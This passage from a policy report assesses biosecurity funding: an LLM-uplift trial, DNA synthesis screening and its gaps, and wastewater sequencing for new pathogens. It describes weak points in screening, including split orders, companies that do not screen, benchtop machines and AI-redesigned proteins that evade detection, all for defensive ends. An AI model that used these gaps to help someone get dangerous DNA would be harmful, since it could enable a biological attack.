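It is much less certain that AI has increased the number of people who could use such DNA. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models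 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes some harm, no effect and more than a doubling. The AI group tended to get further before failing. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. But the models often suggested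 the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Models have improved a great deal since the trial, and staff at Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for it, think it will probably be the last of its kind to find no effect. Participants chose materials from an inventory and never had to persuade a company to sell them DNA, so the trial measured their skill without the obstacle of screening. A funder who justifies screening by AI alone is relying on a forecast of how much models will help. But screening is useful however much they help, because it could stop a trained biologist as well as a novice with a good model.

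### From order to refusal

A customer orders DNA by sending a sequence, a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA (nucleotides). Software compares each stretch of it with sequences of concern, meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the US government's 2024 framework, each stretch was 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A stretch raised concern if its best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Without that exception, companies would stop many ordinary research orders, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones.

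When the software flags an order, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this process from inside a DNA company in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A university virologist who has published work on the pathogen should pass, but a buyer with no institution and no explanation should not. The American health department, in guidance summarized in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also asks companies to record who receives sequences of concern. If a company refuses an order without telling anyone, the buyer can try another company.

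Comparing sequences costs less than checking customers, which by hand means searching publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the manual check would cost 7% to 20% of the price and the assisted check less than 2%. Repeat customers spread the cost over many orders, but a small company with many new customers has a strong reason to skip the check.

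### The free tools and who pays for them

Two free tools are in active development, and they make opposite choices about secrecy. SecureDNA, run by a Swiss foundation, hides both the order and the list of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The DNA company's computer cuts an order into pieces as short as 30 nucleotides and scrambles them with the help of several key servers, which cannot read them. A central database holds the hazards in the same scrambled form and checks for exact matches. The database operator does not learn the customer's trade secrets, and someone who stole the database would also have to break into several key servers to use the list. SecureDNA can also add a new threat for all its users at once.

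Commec, also called the Common Mechanism, comes from IBBIS, a Swiss nonprofit. Companies download the program and its database and run both on their own computers, offline if they wish. Because everything is open, AI developers and outside researchers can test it too. But IBBIS cannot make sure users install updates, and it has been reluctant to put less obvious threats into a database that anyone can read.

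Both tools require a definition of what is dangerous. Export-control laws usually list whole organisms, but software must identify which of their genes are dangerous. In IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, the consortium's organizers report classifying more than 1.1 million sequences. The consortium has more than 30 member organizations, including all the major makers of screening tools.

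The costs in the table below come from Baum and colleagues for SecureDNA and from IBBIS's requests to donors for the other two.

| Project | Cost to a DNA company | Cost of running the project | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | Free; most companies need one $2,000 computer | About $8,000 a year for the prototype, or $50,000 once for equipment that could screen the world's orders for five years | Philanthropic donors |
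| Commec | Free | $206,000 to $420,500 for the next year | The Nuclear Threat Initiative, then IBBIS's founding grant |
| SBRC | Membership fees, which total over $100,000 a year | $162,500 to $539,800 for 2027 | Members, Sentinel Bio and Founders Pledge |

The SecureDNA figures cover computing but not staff, so they probably greatly overstate how much cheaper it is than Commec. Commec's lowest figure covers one full-time developer, computing and overheads. In 2026 IBBIS warned that it had no money for Commec's next year, and that from November it would only maintain the tool unless it found new funding. IBBIS said that large Chinese manufacturers and AI developers already used Commec.

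### What tests of screening have found

Good screening software rarely refuses legitimate orders. Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on anonymized orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. Over 99% of the sequences passed. The system would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to the listed hazards they matched. The developers estimate that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. However, a test on ordinary orders cannot show how often the system would miss an attacker.

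The evidence on dangerous orders is less reassuring. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment in 2006. Such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but the episode drew attention to the problem. In 2009 five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. In 2025 Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to their shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

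These are single orders, but a larger study in 2025 suggested that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, according to IFP, which adds that experts hotly debated the study's methods. Sentinel Bio's staff say that several unpublished studies, one of which they worked on, support the general finding. The researchers withheld those results partly to avoid showing attackers where to order. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. There is good evidence that some companies fail to screen orders adequately, but the public evidence on how many is poor.

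Even a company that screens every order depends on its software. Microsoft and its partners reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools from around 2023 could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognized them. Developers have since repaired the software. IBBIS, which took part in the project, says Commec now catches more than 97% of AI-redesigned proteins, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of redesigned sequences. A redesigned protein that escapes detection is also useless to an attacker if it does not work. Researchers made some harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, and these did not reliably keep their function. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample was small and design tools are improving.

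In June 2026, IFP ranked the use of AI to evade screening below the simpler problem of companies that do not screen at all, since nobody needs AI to order from them. By November, Sentinel Bio's staff were more worried about AI. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are repaired further. Funders of screening software should therefore expect to keep paying for repairs.

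### The law at the end of 2026

American rules have worked mainly through research funding. The health department's guidance, HHS (2023), only recommended baseline standards. The 2024 framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but it let companies attest to their own screening. According to IFP, independent tests later found that some of those companies screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A stricter standard was still due on 13 October 2026 and would require companies to detect dangerous sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

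The White House replaced the framework on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers with trial attacks. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

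The policy does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST is required to carry out its part only if it has the funds. Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would close some of these gaps. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In mid-November, NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

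Britain began with voluntary guidance, and its 2025 biological security strategy named mandatory screening as a priority. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would loosen many rules for the industry but includes a screening requirement, and New Zealand has introduced a bill. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits come from avoiding pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely a synthetic pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that chance, and nobody has measured either.

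### Buyers who shop around

Baum and colleagues report that members of the industry consortium screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. IFP's target for 2030 is for 80% of companies to screen, whatever their output. The share of companies is the better measure of security, because an attacker can order from a small company that doesn't screen.

Sentinel Bio and Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, modelled how coverage affects risk. A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose a share *c* of companies screen, and each of these catches a dangerous order with probability *e*. A buyer who picks a company at random gets the order through with probability 1 − *ce*. After a blocked order, the buyer gives up or gets arrested with probability *r*, and otherwise tries again. The chance that the buyer eventually gets the DNA is

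*P* = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

The table assumes that companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, which is close to IFP's own target for accuracy.

| Companies that screen | First order succeeds | Eventual success if half of blocked buyers stop | Eventual success if 90% of blocked buyers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 92% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 58% |
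| 80% | 28% | 44% | 30% |
| 90% | 19% | 32% | 21% |

If half of blocked buyers stop, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 12. This is why scattered voluntary adoption achieves so little. At 80% coverage, better reporting to the police could matter as much as getting another tenth of the industry to screen. At any coverage level in the table, a buyer who never gives up and never gets caught will eventually succeed, as will one who knows which companies do not screen. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out people who never place an order because they might be checked.

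Sentinel Bio's staff emphasise that deterrence and compare it to the effect of hidden transmitters in cars. In American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, theft fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is too favourable to screening, because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably encounter a transmitter eventually, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once. The staff's own model also finds that patchy screening achieves almost nothing.

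IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, since a list would also help someone seeking dangerous DNA work out which companies don't. The new American policy may make such lists hard to avoid, because scientists with federal grants have to be able to find out which suppliers are certified.

Foreign suppliers limit what Western laws can do alone. The United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, the European Union 11% and China 33%. Rules that reached every American and European company would cover 36%, less than half of the target. But leading Chinese manufacturers have taken steps of their own, and American purchasing rules have some effect abroad. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to one German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening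 at an inflection point* that access to the American market may spread screening without a treaty.

### Split orders and benchtop machines

Short pieces of DNA, called oligonucleotides, are harder to screen than whole genes. Up to five times as many companies make them, and each piece reveals less about its purpose. A customer may also split purchases between companies, none of which can see the others' orders. SecureDNA can check the pieces one by one, but companies would have to share records to find a pattern across their orders, and work on an industry clearinghouse has only begun. Newer techniques for joining short pieces have made the problem more urgent. Joshua and colleagues now say that screening at gene length is not enough by itself.

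Benchtop synthesizers print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company handles the order. Under the new American policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST will verify. But this rule, too, binds only buyers with federal funding. Screening on the machine is technically feasible. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography can make it work even without a network connection, and recommends a system of security certificates. Few benchtop synthesizers are in use so far, and Sentinel Bio's staff argue that building in the checks now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

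### What philanthropy could still buy

Once screening is mandatory, DNA companies and their customers will pay for most of it. A mandate also creates a market for services that now depend on donors. SafelyBio, a start-up that offers customer checks, told potential funders that adoption was its main risk, because DNA companies see such checks as a cost with no commercial benefit. If the law requires the checks, such a business should be able to support itself through sales. Donors who kept paying for routine screening would mostly be saving DNA companies money.

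Free software is a partial exception. It makes adoption cheaper in countries with no mandate, and IBBIS argues that commercial tools may concentrate on what the law requires and neglect more speculative threats. Funding the full 2027 plans of both Commec and the SBRC would cost $883,300. That is less than 1% of the more than $100 million that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expected to give to biosecurity in 2026 (cwbakerlee, 2026, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*). The projects do need funding, but the amount is small, and a second donor would add little once the first had provided it.

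The field could spend more money if it could recruit more people. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and wants five times as many. Commec's minimum budget of $206,000 supports one developer. At that rate, 200 more people would cost about $41 million a year, and recruiting them would take several years.

The most useful grants would pay for work that no company profits from and no agency has taken on. Securing benchtop machines fits best, since as far as Joshua and colleagues could tell in November 2026, nobody was working on it full-time. A clearinghouse for split orders also fits, because each company would bear the cost of sharing its records while everyone would benefit. Independent testing is less certain to fit because NIST may do much of it, so donors could pay for tests until October 2027 and then see whether NIST has the money.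 Advocacy for a law that covers every American supplier could do more than any of these, because such a law would raise coverage, but it may achieve nothing if Congress does not act.

Much of this advice comes from Sentinel Bio, which funds many of the projects it recommends. The field is so small that Commec's former leader now runs Sentinel Bio's DNA programme. But Sentinel Bio's staff say they would give screening a lower priority if new technology made it less reliable. They have also started a programme on other checkpoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Grants for that work would help protect against attackers who don't need to order a genome.

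## Detecting new pathogens early

DNA screening will not prevent every outbreak, and it does nothing about diseases that jump to people from animals. The next chance to limit the harm comes just after the first infections. Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients have the same unusual symptoms. If a virus spread widely for months before making anyone ill, much of the population would be infected before doctors noticed it.

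Metagenomic sequencing might reveal such a virus sooner. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, without choosing in advance which pathogen to look for. SecureBio, an American non-profit, is building a warning system on this method. The project began at MIT as the Nucleic Acid Observatory and is now called SecureBio Detection, according to a progress update from SecureBio (2026).

### From a sewage sample to a public warning

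Testing sewage is the cheapest way to sample a whole city. A treatment plant collects wastewater over a day and sends some to a laboratory, where staff process it to raise the proportion of viruses relative to bacteria. A sequencing machine then records the genetic material as billions of short strings of letters, called reads. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) puts human viruses at roughly one read in 10,000 in CASPER, the network through which SecureBio and its partners sequence American wastewater. Most of the other reads come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers.

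Software can spot measles or influenza by comparing the reads with a library of known genomes. Most wastewater programmes look for known pathogens like these with PCR, a test that copies and detects one chosen stretch of genetic code. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* likens PCR to searching a document for a particular word. PCR is quick and cheap, but it only works if someone already knows which sequence to look for.

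An unknown pathogen has no entry in the library, so the software looks for other signs. One is a read that matches a known virus for part of its length and then changes to something unrelated, which may mean someone has spliced the genome. Another is a sequence that grows more common each week. Analysts review whatever the software flags. As the volume of data grew, SecureBio's reviewers risked getting more flags than they could handle, so AI models now deal with the clear-cut cases. SecureBio says this has cut the human workload by about 80%.

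A flag can still be a false alarm. Laboratories use modified, harmless relatives of HIV to carry genes into cells. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues could not rule out that some of the "HIV" in their wastewater data came from these. Analysts would therefore want to find the flagged sequence again in another sample and piece together more of the genome. Hospitals would then need a PCR test for it to identify patients.

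After that, someone in government has to act. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a meeting of 30 specialists, found weaknesses at this stage. Some American programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and some airport data do not routinely reach the nearest city. Turnaround times vary widely, and Adalja and colleagues recommend explicit targets for both getting a result and acting on it.

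### How much sequencing it takes

How early the system can raise an alarm depends mainly on how many reads come from the pathogen. The expected number in a week is

expected pathogen reads = *n* × *b* × *i*

where *n* is the total number of reads that week, *i* is the weekly incidence (the share of the monitored population that catches the disease that week), and *b* is the share of reads that come from the pathogen per unit of incidence. Researchers estimate *b* from viruses whose incidence they know. Rice (2025), in *Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS*, uses an estimate that when 1% of people catch SARS-CoV-2 in a week, 6 in every 100 million reads come from it. Dividing that share by 1% gives *b* = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

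Suppose a laboratory produces 8 billion reads a week. In a week when 0.1% of people catch the virus, it should expect 8 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.001 = 48 reads from it. Adding up the weeks, the total expected since the outbreak began is *n* × *b* × *C*, where *C* is the share of people who have caught the virus so far. In their cost estimates, Grimm and colleagues treat a virus as detected once 100 of its reads have accumulated, so detection comes when

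*C* = 100 / (8 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁻⁶) = 1/480

or about 0.2% of the monitored population. At 80 billion reads a week, *C* falls to 1 in 4,800. An outbreak has to double about 3.3 times to grow tenfold (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32), so the deeper system gives its warning 3.3 doublings earlier. On Rice's figures, American SARS-CoV-2 infections doubled every 3.9 days in early 2020, which makes the gain about 13 days. Another tenfold increase would gain only another 13 days, for roughly ten times as much sequencing.

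The 100-read threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is not too cautious for a spliced virus. The SARS-CoV-2 genome is about 30,000 letters long. If each read covers 300 of them, about one in 100 of the virus's reads will cross a given splice. A hundred reads would include one such read on average, but more than a third of the time they would include none.

Rice estimated when a wastewater monitoring system would have detected COVID-19 in the United States, assuming a budget of $10 million a year, daily samples from five or ten sites, and five or six days between sample and result. With a threshold of only five sequencing reads, the system would have found the virus between 20 and 23 February 2020, after roughly 11,000 to 19,000 American infections. A system ten times as sensitive would have found it between 8 and 10 February, after 1,300 to 1,900 infections. Rice calls this a very rough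 answer, and five reads would be enough only if someone already knew what to look for. American officials confirmed their first case in January, because China had published the genome and they could test travellers for the virus. When a virus quickly puts people in hospital, doctors may well notice it before a wastewater system of this size detects it.

### Why costs vary so much

Grimm and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site, using data that three teams led by Rothman, Crits-Christoph and Spurbeck had collected in California and Ohio.

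| Virus and method | Share infected at detection | Rothman data | Crits-Christoph data | Spurbeck data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, all genetic material | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, all genetic material | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, all genetic material | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, all genetic material | 0.01% | $7.9 million | $2.0 million | over $1 billion |
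| SARS-CoV-2, with capture probes | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | no estimate |
| SARS-CoV-2, with capture probes | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | no estimate |

Norovirus is cheap to detect in wastewater because it infects the gut and is shed in faeces. SARS-CoV-2 is harder to detect. At the same incidence, its share of sequencing reads differed more than 600-fold between the studies. Grimm and colleagues attribute much of that variation to differences between sewers and laboratory methods. A funder should therefore ask for sensitivity measurements from the sites it would pay for.

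Influenza may be even harder to detect. *Predicting Influenza Abundance in Wastewater Metagenomic Sequencing Data* found that, in samples from the 2023–2024 flu season, influenza A made up about 14 reads per billion in Missouri and 3 per billion in southern California at 1% weekly incidence. The figure for SARS-CoV-2 in the worked example was 60 per billion. At 8 billion reads a week, a new virus like influenza A would reach 100 reads when about 0.9% of people had caught it, based on the Missouri figure, or 4.5%, based on the southern California figure.

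Capture probes make detection much cheaper by pulling chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing, but they may miss a virus unlike any of those chosen. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, a 2023 British study by Child and colleagues, found that sequencing without probes was not sensitive enough to track variants. According to Grimm and colleagues, the same study found it good enough to tell whether a virus was present, which is what an early warning requires.

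Sampling travellers may be a better way to save money. At Boston's airport, McLaren and colleagues found that the share of reads from human viruses was about 13 times as high in pooled aircraft wastewater as in the city's sewage. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 has SARS-CoV-2, the sequencing needed to detect it costs about $1,000 with city wastewater and about $75 with aircraft wastewater. However, the analysis covers four days at one airport, and an aircraft sample contains waste from far fewer people, so it may miss rare infections.

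Nasal swabs avoid the bacteria found in sewage. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* concludes that sequencing many people's swabs together appears more sensitive than sequencing municipal wastewater. The difficulty is recruiting enough people to provide swabs.

IFP has proposed an American system that would combine these sources for up to $100 million a year. Swabbing travellers at 20 airports would cost $44 million and, according to IFP's simulations, detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Testing aircraft wastewater from six airports would cost $10 million and detect a virus before 0.04% had. These are shares of travellers, and nobody has a good understanding of how they relate to infections in the wider population. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio has asked other researchers to help model that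 relationship, including which places a new virus tends to reach first.

### What the running systems have found

CASPER is already large. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites, collected between December 2023 and December 2025. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times, once from what SecureBio describes as a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio adds that nobody has yet counted the measles cases the network missed, so these detections do not show how sensitive it is.

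Sequencing can provide information that a positive PCR test does not. At a site downstream of an international airport, CASPER found mumps that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. The virus had probably come from a recently vaccinated traveller, but a positive PCR test alone might have suggested an outbreak.

A separate study in Missouri produced about 1.1 billion reads from each of 78 weekly samples. According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, the study detected H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024 and an unexpected wave of influenza C. Its SARS-CoV-2 counts tracked PCR results only moderately well, explaining 42% to 47% of the variation in them.

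All of these are known viruses. Finding them shows that sequencing can detect a rare infection in a city's sewage, which is necessary for spotting a new virus. Recognising a pathogen that matches nothing in the library is harder, and the evidence that sequencing can do this still comes mainly from tests that researchers set up themselves.

### How much time a warning buys

SecureBio accepts that detection is worthwhile only if it is fast enough to trigger an effective response. The table extends the worked example to show how many days pass between the sample that brings the total to 100 reads and the point when a tenth of the population has caught the virus, assuming nobody acts to slow its spread.

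| Reads per week | Infections double every | Days until 10% infected | Days left if results take 14 days | Days left if results take 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.9 days | 22 | 8 | 19 |
| 80 billion | 3.9 days | 35 | 21 | 32 |
| 8 billion | 30 days | 168 | 154 | 165 |
| 80 billion | 30 days | 267 | 253 | 264 |

For the fast virus, cutting the turnaround from 14 days to three would bring detection forward by 11 days, almost as much as sequencing ten times as deeply. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio $17.2 million to attempt both within a year, with a target of 80 billion read pairs a week, and to expand its swab programme to three more cities. SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from better transport, automation and data handling. Its fastest turnaround as of March 2026 was seven days, when a local health partner learned on the 16th about measles in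 a sample from the 9th.

Even 32 days is too short to develop a vaccine. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines for epidemics, is working towards developing one in 100 days. Officials facing a fast virus would have to use whatever they had already stored, installed or rehearsed. They would also have to act on limited evidence, perhaps closing schools because of 100 sequencing reads from sewage before any hospital had reported a patient. Waiting for patients would waste most of the warning. Funders of detection should therefore also fund exercises in which officials agree beforehand what they would do at each level of confidence.

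A slow-spreading agent gives defenders more time to respond once they have found it, but finding it can take very long. At 80 billion reads a week, detection in a country of 330 million people comes after about 69,000 infections. Starting from a single case, a virus that doubles every 3.9 days reaches that number in two months, while one that doubles every 30 days takes 16 months. For an incurable disease, 69,000 infections would already be a disaster. Analysts would also have to connect reads scattered over several months.

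An attacker might instead release an agent in many places at once. If the release infects 1,000 people, the outbreak skips its first ten doublings. The alarm and the epidemic both come 39 days sooner, so the time between them stays the same, but officials lose the chance to isolate a single cluster. If the release infects hundreds of thousands of people on the first day, or the agent does not spread between people, there is little or no early growth to detect. Survival would then depend on rapid diagnosis and treatment, and a sewage result two weeks later would help little.

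This kind of surveillance also has less of an advantage against very contagious diseases. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modelled a population resembling deployed troops. They compared continuous environmental sampling with two systems that start sequencing only when triggered, one by patients' symptoms and the other by wearable sensors. Environmental sampling performed best for the original SARS-CoV-2. Its lead over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread easily, few infections were symptomless, or people became infectious quickly. Metagenomic surveillance is therefore most valuable against a contagious disease that stays hidden for a long time. How much a funder should pay for it depends on how likely such a disease is, which nobody has estimated well.

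### Protective equipment, cleaner air and medicines

Zaremba names protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the OpenAI Foundation's biological priorities but offers no evidence for choosing between them. The evidence for each varies considerably.

Respirators are tight-fitting masks that filter the air a person breathes. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of very small test particles, and the filter works the same way whatever virus the particles carry. Protection is lower in practice because air leaks around the edges and people take respirators off to eat. Trials of masks in everyday life have had mixed results, partly because many participants wore them only some of the time. These trials are better evidence about advising the public to wear masks in an ordinary winter than about protecting a trained nurse or power-station operator during a lethal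 epidemic. It is reasonable to stockpile reusable, properly fitting respirators for essential workers now.

Air cleaning lowers the amount of virus in a room. If an infected person gives off virus at a steady rate *E* in a well-mixed room of volume *V*, the concentration of virus settles at *E*/(*λV*), where *λ* is the rate at which ventilation, filters and natural decay remove the virus. Raising *λ* from two to six per hour cuts the concentration by two-thirds. Engineers can measure that reduction reliably, but it is much harder to show how many infections it prevents, because people also catch viruses at close range, before the air has mixed, and in other rooms.

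Far-ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, inactivates airborne viruses. It penetrates skin and eyes much less than the light of older germicidal lamps, so it may be suitable for occupied rooms. It works well in laboratory chambers, but there is little evidence yet that it reduces illness in ordinary buildings. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs. Trials in occupied buildings would be a better use of a grant than large-scale installation.

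Medical countermeasures include vaccines, antiviral drugs and antibodies. The evidence for the successful ones is the strongest of all, because clinical trials can directly measure how many illnesses and deaths they prevent. But that evidence applies only to known pathogens. Most antivirals work against one virus or a few related ones, and nobody can run a trial against a disease that does not exist yet. Surveillance helps doctors use existing treatments. Adalja and colleagues report that wastewater results helped match antibody treatments to the most common variants during the COVID-19 pandemic.

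### Sharing the cost with ordinary outbreaks

Surveillance is useful even if an engineered pandemic never happens, because measles and influenza return every year. In Houston, wastewater monitoring found measles before anyone reported a case. During the American outbreak of H5N1 in dairy cattle, traces of the virus in dairy waste gave evidence of spread before anyone knew how many people had been exposed. But these benefits mostly support surveillance in general, rather than metagenomic sequencing in particular. Local health departments want to know about measles, and PCR is a cheaper way to look for it. The diseases that PCR would miss therefore have to justify most of the extra cost of metagenomic sequencing.

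Funding for routine monitoring can still pay for the sampling sites and trained staff that metagenomic sequencing also needs, but in the United States that funding is shrinking. Adalja and colleagues report that federal spending on genomic surveillance averaged about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, which paid for some 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. It fell to about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. IFP's metagenomic system could cost more than that whole request. Philanthropy is unlikely to fill a gap of $200 million a year, but it can pay for sequencing that health departments have little reason to buy, as long as someone keeps collecting the samples.

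### What AI companies have contributed

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model with restricted access, instead of cash. Buntz (2026) reported the launch on 29 May in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites projects on disease surveillance, epidemic modelling, countermeasures and measures that do not involve drugs. OpenAI has also opened the model to selected American and allied government teams.

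OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the first partners' plans. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI could help select better countermeasure candidates, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add the model to a protein-engineering platform, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work. As expected at launch, the announcement reports no finished countermeasure or detection tool. In a later action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI expects partnerships to produce evidence of how advanced AI can strengthen biological resilience. A funder should wait for that evidence before counting the programme as a defence.

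SecureBio's automated review of flagged reads is a more concrete result, though the 80% saving is SecureBio's own figure. SecureBio also tests AI companies' models for biological risk, so money from the OpenAI Foundation could create a conflict of interest. SecureBio says that the grant can pay only for detection work, that a separate team with its own budget evaluates the models, and that the terms do not limit what SecureBio may publish.

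SecureBio's most immediate constraint is the cost of sequencing supplies, which free model access would not remove. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but that cost has kept it running well below capacity.

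## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

So far AI has given biological defence little beyond faster review of data, but in software it already finds many serious flaws and writes some of the repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about software, however, depends on defenders fixing nearly every flaw, and a fix protects a system only once it is installed. A funder therefore needs to know which of these steps AI has made cheaper. The best figures come from a government competition and a programme run by Anthropic.

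### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built programs to find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Any team could enter, but the programs had to run without human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The government offered $29.5 million in prizes, and DARPA (2024) required finalists to release their programs so other defenders could use them.

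The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew how many the systems missed. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code in the August 2025 final and together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA has also published higher rates of 86% and 68%, which match a total of 63 challenges instead of 70 flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. In the final, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, an older language that most operating systems use.

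The competition's best-known figure is a cost of $152 per successful task. A task could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it or assessing a report about it, and several teams often succeeded at the same one. Computing and AI models cost $359,000 in total across about 2,400 successful tasks, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single team would have avoided the duplication, so its cost per patch would probably lie between $152 and $8,300. Both figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the systems. They also exclude the work of persuading maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, to accept patches, which wasn't needed for planted flaws.

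DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software and work with its maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws when the offer ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. That reward doesn't measure what the work cost the finalists, but it is a better guide than $152 to what a funder might have to pay for each flaw found in software that people use.

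### Project Glasswing

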